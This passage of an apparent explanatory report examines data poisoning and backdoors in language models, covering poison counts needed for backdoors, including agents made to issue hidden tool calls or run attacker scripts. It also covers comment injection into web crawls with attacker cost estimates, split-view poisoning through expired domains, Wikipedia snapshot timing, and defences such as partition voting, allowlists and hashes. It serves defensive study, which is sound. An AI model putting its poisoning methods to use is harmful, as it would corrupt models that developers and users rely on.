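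Examples that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. This suggests that developers who train in stages should put their best-checked data last and be reluctant to cut it.

### Harder backdoors need more poisons

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold in other settings. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, with no curation or other defence. They didn't test whether pretraining backdoors would survive the full process of turning a language model into an assistant.

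Work from 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned records matters, but finds very different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned records reached 90% success, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. It showed no steady trend with the poison rate.

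In the same experiments, a backdoor stayed hidden only if there was enough clean data. When poisoned records outnumbered clean ones, the model started misbehaving even without the trigger. Hiding a backdoor in a very small dataset might therefore be impossible, because the attacker would need more poisoned records than there are clean ones. This is an extrapolation, since the smallest clean set in the experiments had 795 records.

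Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a rare trigger string and 0.1% poison (about 500,000 documents), the backdoor worked on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' 250, it worked on only 1.4%. Both figures come from single runs, and a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

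Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison. With a file path as the trigger and 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so these results can't separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poison rate.

The trigger's complexity matters too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that require several strings to appear together. When the trigger needed ten strings, the model in most runs failed to learn it well enough from 10,000 examples.

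### When the poison rate matters

Someone who wants to make a model generally worse faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of a language model's pretraining data and measured how much its perplexity on clean text increased. The relative increase, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

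The measured exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Standard reasoning suggests it should be 2, because a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the bottom of a smooth error curve, error grows with the square of that distance.

To explain this, they solved a simplified regression problem in which rare examples carry much of the information. The exponent was $q/(q+2)$ when the number of features was a fixed fraction of the number of records, and $2 - 2/q$ when records were plentiful, where $q$ is higher if extreme examples are rarer. For $q = 4$, these are about 0.67 and 1.5. At a poison rate of 0.1%, $\varepsilon^{0.67}$ is about 0.01 and $\varepsilon^{1.5}$ is about 0.00003, so a small amount of poison does much less harm when records are plentiful. Randomly removing records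 could therefore hurt the defender even though the poison rate stays the same. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because the model is simplified and the comparison ignores the constant $C$.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number sequences written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. The sequences contained no German, but every prompt mentioned the name Michael. Training on these sequences alone had no visible effect. When they added 100,000 ordinary number sequences with other names or no name in the prompts, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

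Their explanation is that the poisons alone don't show the model what the German goes with. It could be the name or the number task, and training favours the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the name. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the model learns, with $n_p$ poisons and $n_c$ clean records:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

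Here $q$ (unrelated to the $q$ above) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with $q = 1$, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned records alone and 76% when the clean data is added. Keeping a random tenth of all the records lowers the 76% to 24%, so a random cut still helps.

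A defender can't rely on withholding clean data to weaken the attack, because an attacker could submit the contrasting examples along with the poisons. Extra clean data also didn't always help the attack. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisons however much clean data there was, and at very low poison rates extra clean data weakened the attack. Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned small models, so the results may differ for pretraining. They also cite earlier work in which dilution did protect the model. A backdoor planted through human preference ratings failed when the attacker controlled less than about 5% of the ratings.

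### The most that any defence could tolerate

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs at least $n$ clean records to classify a given input correctly, then no defence with $N$ training records can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisons. They assume that the attacker knows what honest data look like and can remove records as well as insert them.

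Intuitively, if one record in every $n$ is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from will contain a poisoned record on average.

Their more general argument uses two possible worlds, $U$ and $V$, in which the same input has different correct answers. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two worlds. Telling the worlds apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean records. An attacker can make $N$ records from $U$ look exactly as if they came from $V$ by changing about $\delta N$ of them. When the number of clean records needed, $n$, is about $1/\delta$, the attacker has to poison about $N/n$ records.

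Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few idealised tasks, but the general claim remains unproven. In one task, the learner only has to match $k$ groups of inputs to $k$ labels. This takes on the order of $k$ clean records, and an attacker can defeat any defence by altering about $1/k$ of the dataset. The conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overstate the danger to overall accuracy, because one set of poisons may not be able to cause errors on many different inputs at once.

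### Why both results can be true

The conjecture may seem to contradict Souly and colleagues. It implies that a dataset ten times larger could withstand ten times as many poisoned records, whereas they found that 250 were enough at every size.

But the conjecture is about the best possible defence, and Souly and colleagues used none. Ordinary training learns a link between a trigger and gibberish if it sees enough examples, and it doesn't check how many independent records support that link. Extra honest records would help a defence that made such a comparison, but they do little for a model that simply learns from everything. The ceiling can therefore rise with the dataset while an undefended model stays just as vulnerable. (The conjecture also covers classification rather than open-ended text, so the two results aren't directly comparable anyway.)

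A developer who collects less data therefore loses little protection against backdoors if they have no defence, but may lose a lot if they have a good one.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. A dataset of 10 million records contains 250 poisoned records, and the developer keeps a random 40% of the dataset. In the last column, the original data are clean and the attacker inserts 250 poisoned records after the cut. The tolerance row assumes that the task needs $n = 20{,}000$ clean records and that the unknown constant in the conjecture is 1.

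| | Before the cut | Poisons present before the cut | Poisons inserted after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 10,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,250 |
| Poison count | 250 | about 100 | 250 |
| Poison rate | 0.0025% | 0.0025% | 0.00625% |
| Best possible tolerance, $N/n$ | 500 | 200 | 200 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the dataset, cutting an already poisoned dataset helps. Keeping a random 40% of a dataset that contains 250 poisoned records would leave about 100 of them (between about 85 and 115 in most draws). An attacker who expected the cut would have to plant 625 to get 250 through. For Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, going from 250 to 100 could make the attack fail. The cut would not protect against poisoned records added later.

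If an attack's success depends on the share of training records that are poisoned, cutting the dataset helps only an attacker who adds poisoned records after the cut, because the same number of them then makes up two and a half times as large a share.

The conjecture leads to much the same conclusion as the poison rate, because a tolerance of $N/n$ poisons is a rate of $1/n$ whatever the size of the dataset. The random cut reduces the poisons from 250 to 100 and the tolerance from 500 to 200, so the ratio stays the same. If the attacker instead inserts 250 poisons after the cut, that exceeds the 200 that even the best defence could withstand.

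The middle column is probably closer to the case of web data, because an attacker usually posts text before a developer decides how much of a crawl to keep. The last column fits a hospital that collects fewer records but leaves its online survey open.

### Voting among many models

Some defences get stronger with more data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A hash function turns each record's contents into a number that determines which part it goes to. Adding a poisoned record therefore can't move any other record, so it affects only one classifier and at most one vote. Altering an existing record can affect two votes, because it amounts to deleting one record and inserting another.

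This guarantees that a prediction won't change if the number of poisoned records is small enough. Suppose the hospital trains 101 classifiers, and 71 rate a patient as high-risk while 30 disagree. Each inserted record can change at most one vote. Twenty could at worst narrow the result to 51 to 50, so they can't change the answer, whatever they contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the model if it were trained without poisoned records.

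The guarantee varies greatly between tasks. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted poisons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The training sets are about the same size, but recognising objects in photographs takes more examples, so each classifier needs a larger share of the data, which leaves fewer classifiers to vote.

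Small datasets weaken the defence for the same reason. If each classifier needs $n$ records, $N$ records can support only $N/n$ classifiers. If the hospital's classifiers each need 5,000 records, it can train 20 with 100,000 records, and a unanimous vote withstands nine poisoned records. With 10,000 records it can train only two, and a single poisoned record can produce a tie. The hospital could split the data into smaller parts instead, but the classifiers would make more mistakes and the votes would be closer.

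Since the number of tolerated poisons grows with $N/n$, Wang and colleagues conclude that partition voting is close to the best possible defence if their conjecture is true. The conjecture also suggests that methods that learn from less data are better used to train more classifiers than to shrink the dataset. They trained the classifiers with more varied alterations of each image, which on CIFAR-10 gave similar accuracy from about half as many records. They then kept the full dataset and trained more classifiers, each on fewer records. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisons the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of traffic-sign images, a gain that deleting the spare records would have prevented.

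*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a stronger guarantee from the same data by using each record in several classifiers, in a planned pattern. But voting looks impractical for pretraining large language models. Even if all the models agree, withstanding 250 poisoned records takes at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text. Free-form answers are also much harder to put to a vote than labels.

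### Choosing which records to drop

Developers who shrink a dataset often choose which records to keep instead of cutting at random. Pruning removes the records that seem least useful for training, and a coreset is a small subset chosen so that a model trained on it is nearly as good as one trained on the whole dataset. Either method can defend against poisoning better or worse than a random cut. If a pruning rule discarded 60% of the records in the worked example but kept every poisoned record, the result would match the last column of the table.

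*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) explains that most coreset methods choose records that are either representative of the data or informative to the model. Choosing informative records seems risky, because a mislabelled poison is hard to learn and may therefore look informative. Choosing representative records should remove odd-looking poisons but could easily keep a clean-label poison.

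The paper reports that, in practice, ordinary coreset methods weaken backdoors but don't exclude every poison, partly because of randomness in the selection. How much partial removal helps depends on the attack. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned examples, removing 60% of them might be enough to stop it if the attacker planted 300, but not if the attacker planted 3,000.

The paper's own method treats a poisoned dataset as containing two tasks, the intended one and the backdoor, and searches for a coreset of the intended task alone. Needing only part of the honest data is an advantage, because the defender can discard any doubtful record and so lower the risk of keeping poisoned ones. As with feature selection, though, an attacker may be able to influence which records are chosen by writing poisons that look like good examples of the intended task.

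## How much exposure is removed by cutting untrusted sources?

Exposure is the chance that a planted document ends up in the training set, and cutting a source removes all the exposure that comes through it. A source that supplies only a small share of the data can still give an attacker a practical way to plant documents, so which data a developer cuts can matter more than how much. Some exposure can remain even after every untrusted source is cut, because strangers can write on many otherwise reliable sites and trusted publishers may have their own reasons to plant documents.

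Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of crawled web pages. Discarding every page with comments would stop attackers from poisoning the data through comments, provided the developer finds all of those pages. Discarding a random 90% of the crawl would remove far more pages, but an attacker could compensate by planting ten times as many comments.

### How a comment gets into a training set

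Graf and colleagues break exposure down into three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

$P(\text{injectable})$ is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page. $P(\text{captured})$ is the chance that the added text appears in the plain text the developer extracts from the page. $P(\text{not filtered})$ is the chance that a page whose extracted text includes the addition then passes the developer's filters.

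They estimated the first probability, 3.4%, from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 release of Common Crawl. For the other two, they used saved pages and posted nothing on the live web, to avoid harming real sites. They replaced the existing comments on these pages with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then extracted the text with the tool that the developers of Dolma 3, an open training set, had used. The tool kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

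Most of the losses came from Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

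Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The first figure is a share of crawled pages and Wikipedia's is a share of the dataset, so they aren't strictly comparable, and the comparison probably understates the attacker's reach. If other pages pass the filters about as often as pages with comments do, someone who commented on every available page would reach about 2.4% of the filtered documents.

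### How many comments an attacker would need

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs about $n/p$ attempts to get $n$ poisoned documents into the training set. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough, which would take about 186,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, to allow for lower inclusion rates.

These totals include the 96.6% of pages that have no comments, which an attacker would simply skip. The number of comments the attacker has to post is much smaller:

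$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

A careful attacker might need even fewer comments. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it rather than its wording. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned versions. Having GPT-4.1 revise the planted text over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. Since Dolma 3's filters are public, an attacker could run them on candidate pages and comment only on those that pass. The comments would then only have to survive text extraction, and about 350 would be enough. Keeping the filters private would make this harder.

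The formula also leaves out some things that favour the defender. It assumes that the crawler visits the page after the attacker has posted, and that the site's spam protection lets the comment through. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this protection from saved pages, so they may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could use. In a separate count, they found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) allowed commenting without an account. At the same survival rate, commenting on all 84,429 would still put about 3,300 poisoned documents in the training set.

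It is less clear that 250 comments would have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents, because each document contained hundreds of random tokens after the trigger, while these comments are a few dozen words long.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planting text in training data would change a model's preferences. They wrote short exchanges about three pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, that favoured one over the other. They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at up to 0.1% of all tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, a step known as instruction tuning.

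The score is how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added to this score.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
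|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison had a clear effect at every model size. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect of 0.1% poison, while the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of competitors, differences of a point or two could be noise. The poisons in this table looked like chat transcripts, which a filter could easily spot. When the attackers removed the speaker labels to make the text look more natural, the effect on the two largest models disappeared after tuning.

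The results before tuning fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data. Larger models trained on more text, so 0.1% of the smallest model's data and 0.01% of the 709-million-parameter model's data are both between 2.6 and 2.9 million tokens. Poisoning that much data raised the smallest model's score by 18.6 points and the larger model's by 17.6 points.

But those are large amounts of poison. If a comment is about 50 tokens long, even the lowest rate for the largest model amounts to roughly 10,000 comments in the training set. To get that many through the filters, an attacker would have to post about 250,000. That seems like a lot of effort to create a preference that instruction tuning then mostly removes, but the same may not be true of backdoors or much larger models.

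### Comparing defences

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a defence that cuts any one of them to a tenth makes the attacker do ten times as much work. Graf and colleagues propose several defences but don't test any of them. A developer could strip out comments before extracting the text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare snapshots of the same page and treat new comments as suspicious.

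The table below estimates how many comments an attacker would need to post to get 250 into the training set. The assumptions in the middle column are illustrative.

| Defence | Assumption | Comments needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,300 |
| Strip out comments | The software misses 10% of them | 63,000 |
| Strip out comments | The software misses 1% of them | 630,000 |
| Keep only a tenth of pages with open forms | The attacker posts only on those pages | 63,000 |
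| Keep only a tenth of pages with open forms | The attacker posts on all pages with comments | 7,900 |
| Keep only a tenth of pages with open forms | The attacker creates accounts and avoids open forms | 6,300 |
| Compare snapshots | The developer catches half of new planted comments | 13,000 |

Stripping out comments looks best, because it could nearly eliminate this exposure while keeping the articles. It would remove much more of the content on forums and question-and-answer sites, which consist mostly of comments. It also has to be very thorough, because software can post comments automatically, and having to post 63,000 instead of 6,300 may not deter an attacker much.

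Giving less weight to pages with open forms is easy to get around, because about three-quarters of pages with comments require an account instead, and an attacker can create one. Comparing snapshots can't identify a planted comment on a page that the developer has never crawled before, and on other pages honest comments also appear between crawls. Dropping every new comment would come close to removing all comments.

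Website owners can help by reducing $P(\text{injectable})$. WordPress, a common system for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments. On test copies of WordPress with default settings, Graf and colleagues used three automated methods to post comments without an account. Stricter WordPress defaults could therefore protect a large share of the exposed pages without developers having to discard data.

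A developer can also use the formula to avoid cutting data unnecessarily. Anyone who buys online advertising can put words on other people's pages, but $P(\text{captured})$ is effectively zero for adverts loaded by scripts, so dropping pages because of them would lose data for no benefit. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text adverts. Nearly all the slots were empty, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts loaded in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the text it could read came from an advertiser. The count excluded sponsored articles and other adverts that site owners place directly, so the result doesn't apply to them.

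### Rewriting text instead of cutting it

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This adds another term to the formula, the chance that the poison survives rewriting. To test this, Graf and colleagues took documents that had already passed the quality filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

How often the poison survived depended on whether it relied on exact wording or on meaning. Backdoors that used gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and those that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. For backdoors meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%, but the harmful answers survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

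On these figures, rewriting would raise the number of comments needed for 250 inclusions from 6,300 to over 500,000 for the gibberish backdoor, but only to about 9,700 for a false claim. That makes sense, since a faithful paraphrase of a false statement is still false. Some hidden poisons may also survive rewriting. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuning poison still worked after another model had paraphrased every training example.

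### Building a dataset from approved sources

An allowlist is a list of approved sources, and the developer excludes everything else. Unlike a list of banned sites, it removes exposure through sites that no one has thought to check. The main drawback is that it also excludes honest data from unapproved sources.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset this way. *The Common Pile v0.1* contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. The researchers aimed to respect copyright, but some of their checks resemble those a defender against poisoning might use. They accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, and rejected several with unreliable licensing information.

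To collect web pages for The Common Pile v0.1, its creators searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for open-licence markers. They then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, keeping only those whose entire content had a suitable licence, and hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels. Few developers could inspect every page in a web crawl, but this example shows that they can check a list of major sources.

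The resulting dataset was good enough to train a useful model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget on over half of the benchmarks, although the others had trained on unlicensed text. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the benchmarks.

Kandpal and colleagues didn't test the dataset's resistance to poisoning, and an open licence doesn't limit who can write the text. Some of their sources would be hard for an outsider to alter, such as court decisions, parliamentary records and books published before 1929. Outsiders can contribute more easily to others, including wikis, Stack Exchange questions and answers, GitHub comments and public chat logs. Patent applications fall in between, because an outsider can write one but has to pay a fee and go through a formal process. A defender would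 need to assess each source by who can add text to it and how hard it is to do so.

Using fewer sources can also increase the effect of any poison that gets through. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their smaller sources six times during the 1-trillion-token run because they assumed these were high quality. In a run twice as long, they repeated some sources up to 16 times. They would have repeated any poisoned document in those sources just as often.

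They also used only selected high-quality sources in the last stage of training. This is sensible if the sources are clean, since Souly and colleagues found that later clean data weakened a backdoor. But if an attacker had poisoned one of those sources, no further pretraining would follow to weaken the effect. Sources that a developer repeats or saves for last therefore need the most careful checks.

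### When a trusted source is the problem

Suppose a developer uses 3,000 sources, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and any one of them could supply enough poison for an attack. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. With only 30 of the sources, it falls to 3%. But with a short list of trusted sources, attackers also know where to concentrate.

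That is a large improvement, but attackers may respond by putting more effort into each remaining source. In this example, the benefit would disappear if the chance of compromising each one rose from 0.1% to about 9.5%. Such a rise seems unlikely for a well-defended archive but quite possible for a small site with one administrator. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work that showed how attackers could target known sources by editing Wikipedia or buying expired web domains that a dataset still relied on.

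An institution may also want to influence readers through its own publications, in which case no outsider has to break in. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open training set, for text similar to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or that appeared in a Communist Party study app. The companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched.

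Waight and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The articles were much more concentrated than they would be in a full pretraining dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models.

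Most state media content is probably not data poisoning in the strict sense, because states have long published it to influence people. But Waight and colleagues argue that states and other powerful institutions now have more reason to use the media they control to shape language models. An allowlist that treats official publications as safe would let this material in. Removing official websites wouldn't remove all of it, because other sites may reprint the articles. For political topics, a developer may get more protection from including publishers with opposing interests than from choosing only the most official ones.

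### Limiting what each source can do

A developer can also keep a source but restrict its influence with a contributor cap, which limits how many records any one person or organisation can supply. In the earlier hospital example, an outsider submitted 100 false records through an online survey. If the hospital accepted at most two records per person, the outsider would need 50 identities. This is a real obstacle if the hospital checks identity documents, but not if it only asks for an email address.

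For web data, a developer could cap the number of documents from each domain. With a cap of ten, an attacker who wanted to plant 250 documents on their own websites would need 25 domains instead of one. But the cap would do little to stop an attacker who posts comments, because they already spread the poison across many other people's sites.

Hoang proposes going further and training the model so that each source has limited influence, however many records it supplies. The method, called source-based learning, first averages the error over all the records from one source. It then calculates a single gradient for that source and combines the sources' gradients using a rule that resists extreme values, such as the geometric median:

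$$g = \mathrm{Agg}\big(\nabla \ell(\alpha; D_1), \dots, \nabla \ell(\alpha; D_S)\big)$$

Here $D_s$ is the data from source $s$, $S$ is the number of sources, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is the combining rule. Suppose 100 honest clinics each supply 1,000 records and one malicious clinic supplies 20,000. If the hospital pools the records, 17% of them come from the malicious clinic. With source-based learning, that clinic is one of 101 sources, and sending more records doesn't give it more votes.

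There may be a second benefit. Averaging many records from the same source cancels some of the random variation that makes individual honest records so weak in high dimensions, so each honest source gives a clearer signal. Suppose that there are $H$ honest sources with $N$ records each and $P$ malicious sources. Hoang conjectures that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the attackers could dictate a linear model's parameters once the number of features, $D$, reaches about

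$$D \approx N\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

The corresponding threshold for individual records has no factor of $N$. If each source supplied 1,000 records, the model could therefore have about 1,000 times as many features before the same proportion of attackers could take it over. Hoang could not prove this, because the part of the original proof that limits random variation does not easily extend to groups of records.

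The argument also assumes that honest sources agree about the relationship the model is meant to learn. But the same symptom might predict different diseases at a children's hospital and at a clinic for older people. Hoang cites earlier work proving that such differences make a model more vulnerable. A rule designed to resist unusual gradients could also suppress those from an honest clinic with unusual patients, while missing malicious clinics that imitate the majority.

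As with caps, the protection depends on what counts as a source. Someone who registers 50 fake clinics gets 50 votes. On the web, counting each site as one source would stop any one site from dominating, but an attacker who comments on thousands of sites would have a small influence on each. To limit that attacker's total influence, a developer would have to separate comments from the pages they appear on and group them by author, which is difficult when one person can run thousands of accounts.

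## Do retention limits reduce the risk of tampering?

Retention limits reduce the risk that someone will alter stored data before a model trains on it, because nobody can alter records that no longer exist. Integrity checks, which reveal changes to stored records, can reduce this risk further without deleting anything. Neither measure helps with records that were already false when the organisation collected them. Deletion can make an organisation less secure by destroying evidence that investigators need after an attack or by leaving developers without a trustworthy copy of the data.

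### The case for deleting sooner

Suppose that each month there is a 0.5% chance that an insider or intruder alters the hospital's stored records without anyone noticing. If the risk is the same every month and each month is independent, the chance of at least one undetected alteration in $t$ months is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^t$$

A 0.5% monthly chance of tampering comes to about 6% over 12 months and 26% over 60. The 0.5% is an assumption, since undetected tampering is hard to count.

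If the hospital deletes every record after 12 months, only alterations from the past year can remain in its data, so the risk at each retraining stays at or below 6%. If it keeps everything, the risk keeps rising. Earlier deletion also limits how many models an altered record can affect. A hospital that retrains once a year would use each record five times if it kept records for five years, but only once if it deleted them after a year.

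This argument depends on the hospital reusing its data. If it trains one model and never returns to the archive, later changes to the archive can't affect any model. The calculation also assumes that each month of storage adds new risk, which may be wrong. An administrator who has write access and already intends to alter the records could do so in the first week, long before any realistic deletion date.

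### Making changes detectable

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The hospital can therefore calculate a hash when a record arrives, calculate it again before training, and compare the two.

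If this check catches 99% of alterations, the monthly chance of undetected tampering falls from 0.5% to 0.005%, and the chance over 60 months from 26% to 0.3%. On these figures, keeping data for five years with hashes is about 20 times safer than keeping it for one year without them.

The 99% would be far too optimistic if the hospital stored the hashes alongside the records, because an intruder could edit a record and then replace its hash. A digital signature makes this harder, since producing a valid one requires a secret key. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Developers often build such a log by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

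*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends hashes, signatures and append-only logs. It advises organisations to sign a dataset when they take it in and to have whoever revises it sign the revision. If someone permanently crops an image, for example, the organisation should store the result as a new entry and document the change.

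Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker could get past a defence by breaking into the server after the data has been checked but before training begins. If the hospital compares hashes as it loads the records for training, an attacker has very little time to do this, so how long the hospital has stored the records hardly matters.

A mismatched hash shows that a record has changed, but not what it used to contain. To restore the record, the hospital needs a clean copy. Without one, it has to discard the record, so an attacker could get rid of genuine records by altering them.

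Hashes don't protect against data that was already bad when it arrived. If an outsider submits 100 false records through the hospital's online survey, the hospital will hash them as they are, and they will pass every later hash check. A valid signature can show which account approved a record, but not whether the person using that account was honest. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits. They can help to establish that a file is authentic, but not that its content is true.

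### When keeping too little creates the risk

Some dataset publishers don't keep the data. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions, and developers download the images from the original websites. Publishers distribute lists like this because of storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. The images can change after the publisher has checked them, even though keeping only the addresses may look like good data minimisation.

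*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack on this weakness "split-view poisoning", because the publisher and the developer see different versions of the data. An attacker can buy expired website domains and put any image at the old addresses, while the captions in the published list stay the same.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, for 60 US dollars. Older lists tended to be more exposed because more of their domains had expired. Expired domains accounted for 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. Even a new list can be exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its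 images for 1,000 dollars.

To test whether this would be enough to affect a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none.

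The second weakness that Carlini and colleagues identified affects datasets made from periodic snapshots, such as those of Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the page is copied before the revert, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. English articles were copied in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

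"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages studied. Limits on how fast people can edit, and bans on abusive users, would probably keep the real figures lower. Replacing old snapshots with new ones helps against this attack, because an old snapshot keeps the malicious edit even after someone reverts it on the live page.

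### Defences for links and snapshots

Publishers of link-based datasets can guard against altered images by publishing a hash of each image and having the download software discard any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, publishers added SHA-256 hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that probably made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

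Adoption of cryptographic hashes was incomplete as of the paper's 2024 revision. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had none. COYO-700M used perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. PubFig and another older face dataset included cryptographic hashes, but most available download scripts did not check them.

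Strict checking can also discard a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would therefore lose two-thirds of the dataset. Most of the changed images were probably harmless, since website owners often resize or re-encode images for ordinary reasons. Keeping a copy of the images would have avoided this loss, but it would have required storage and might have caused legal trouble.

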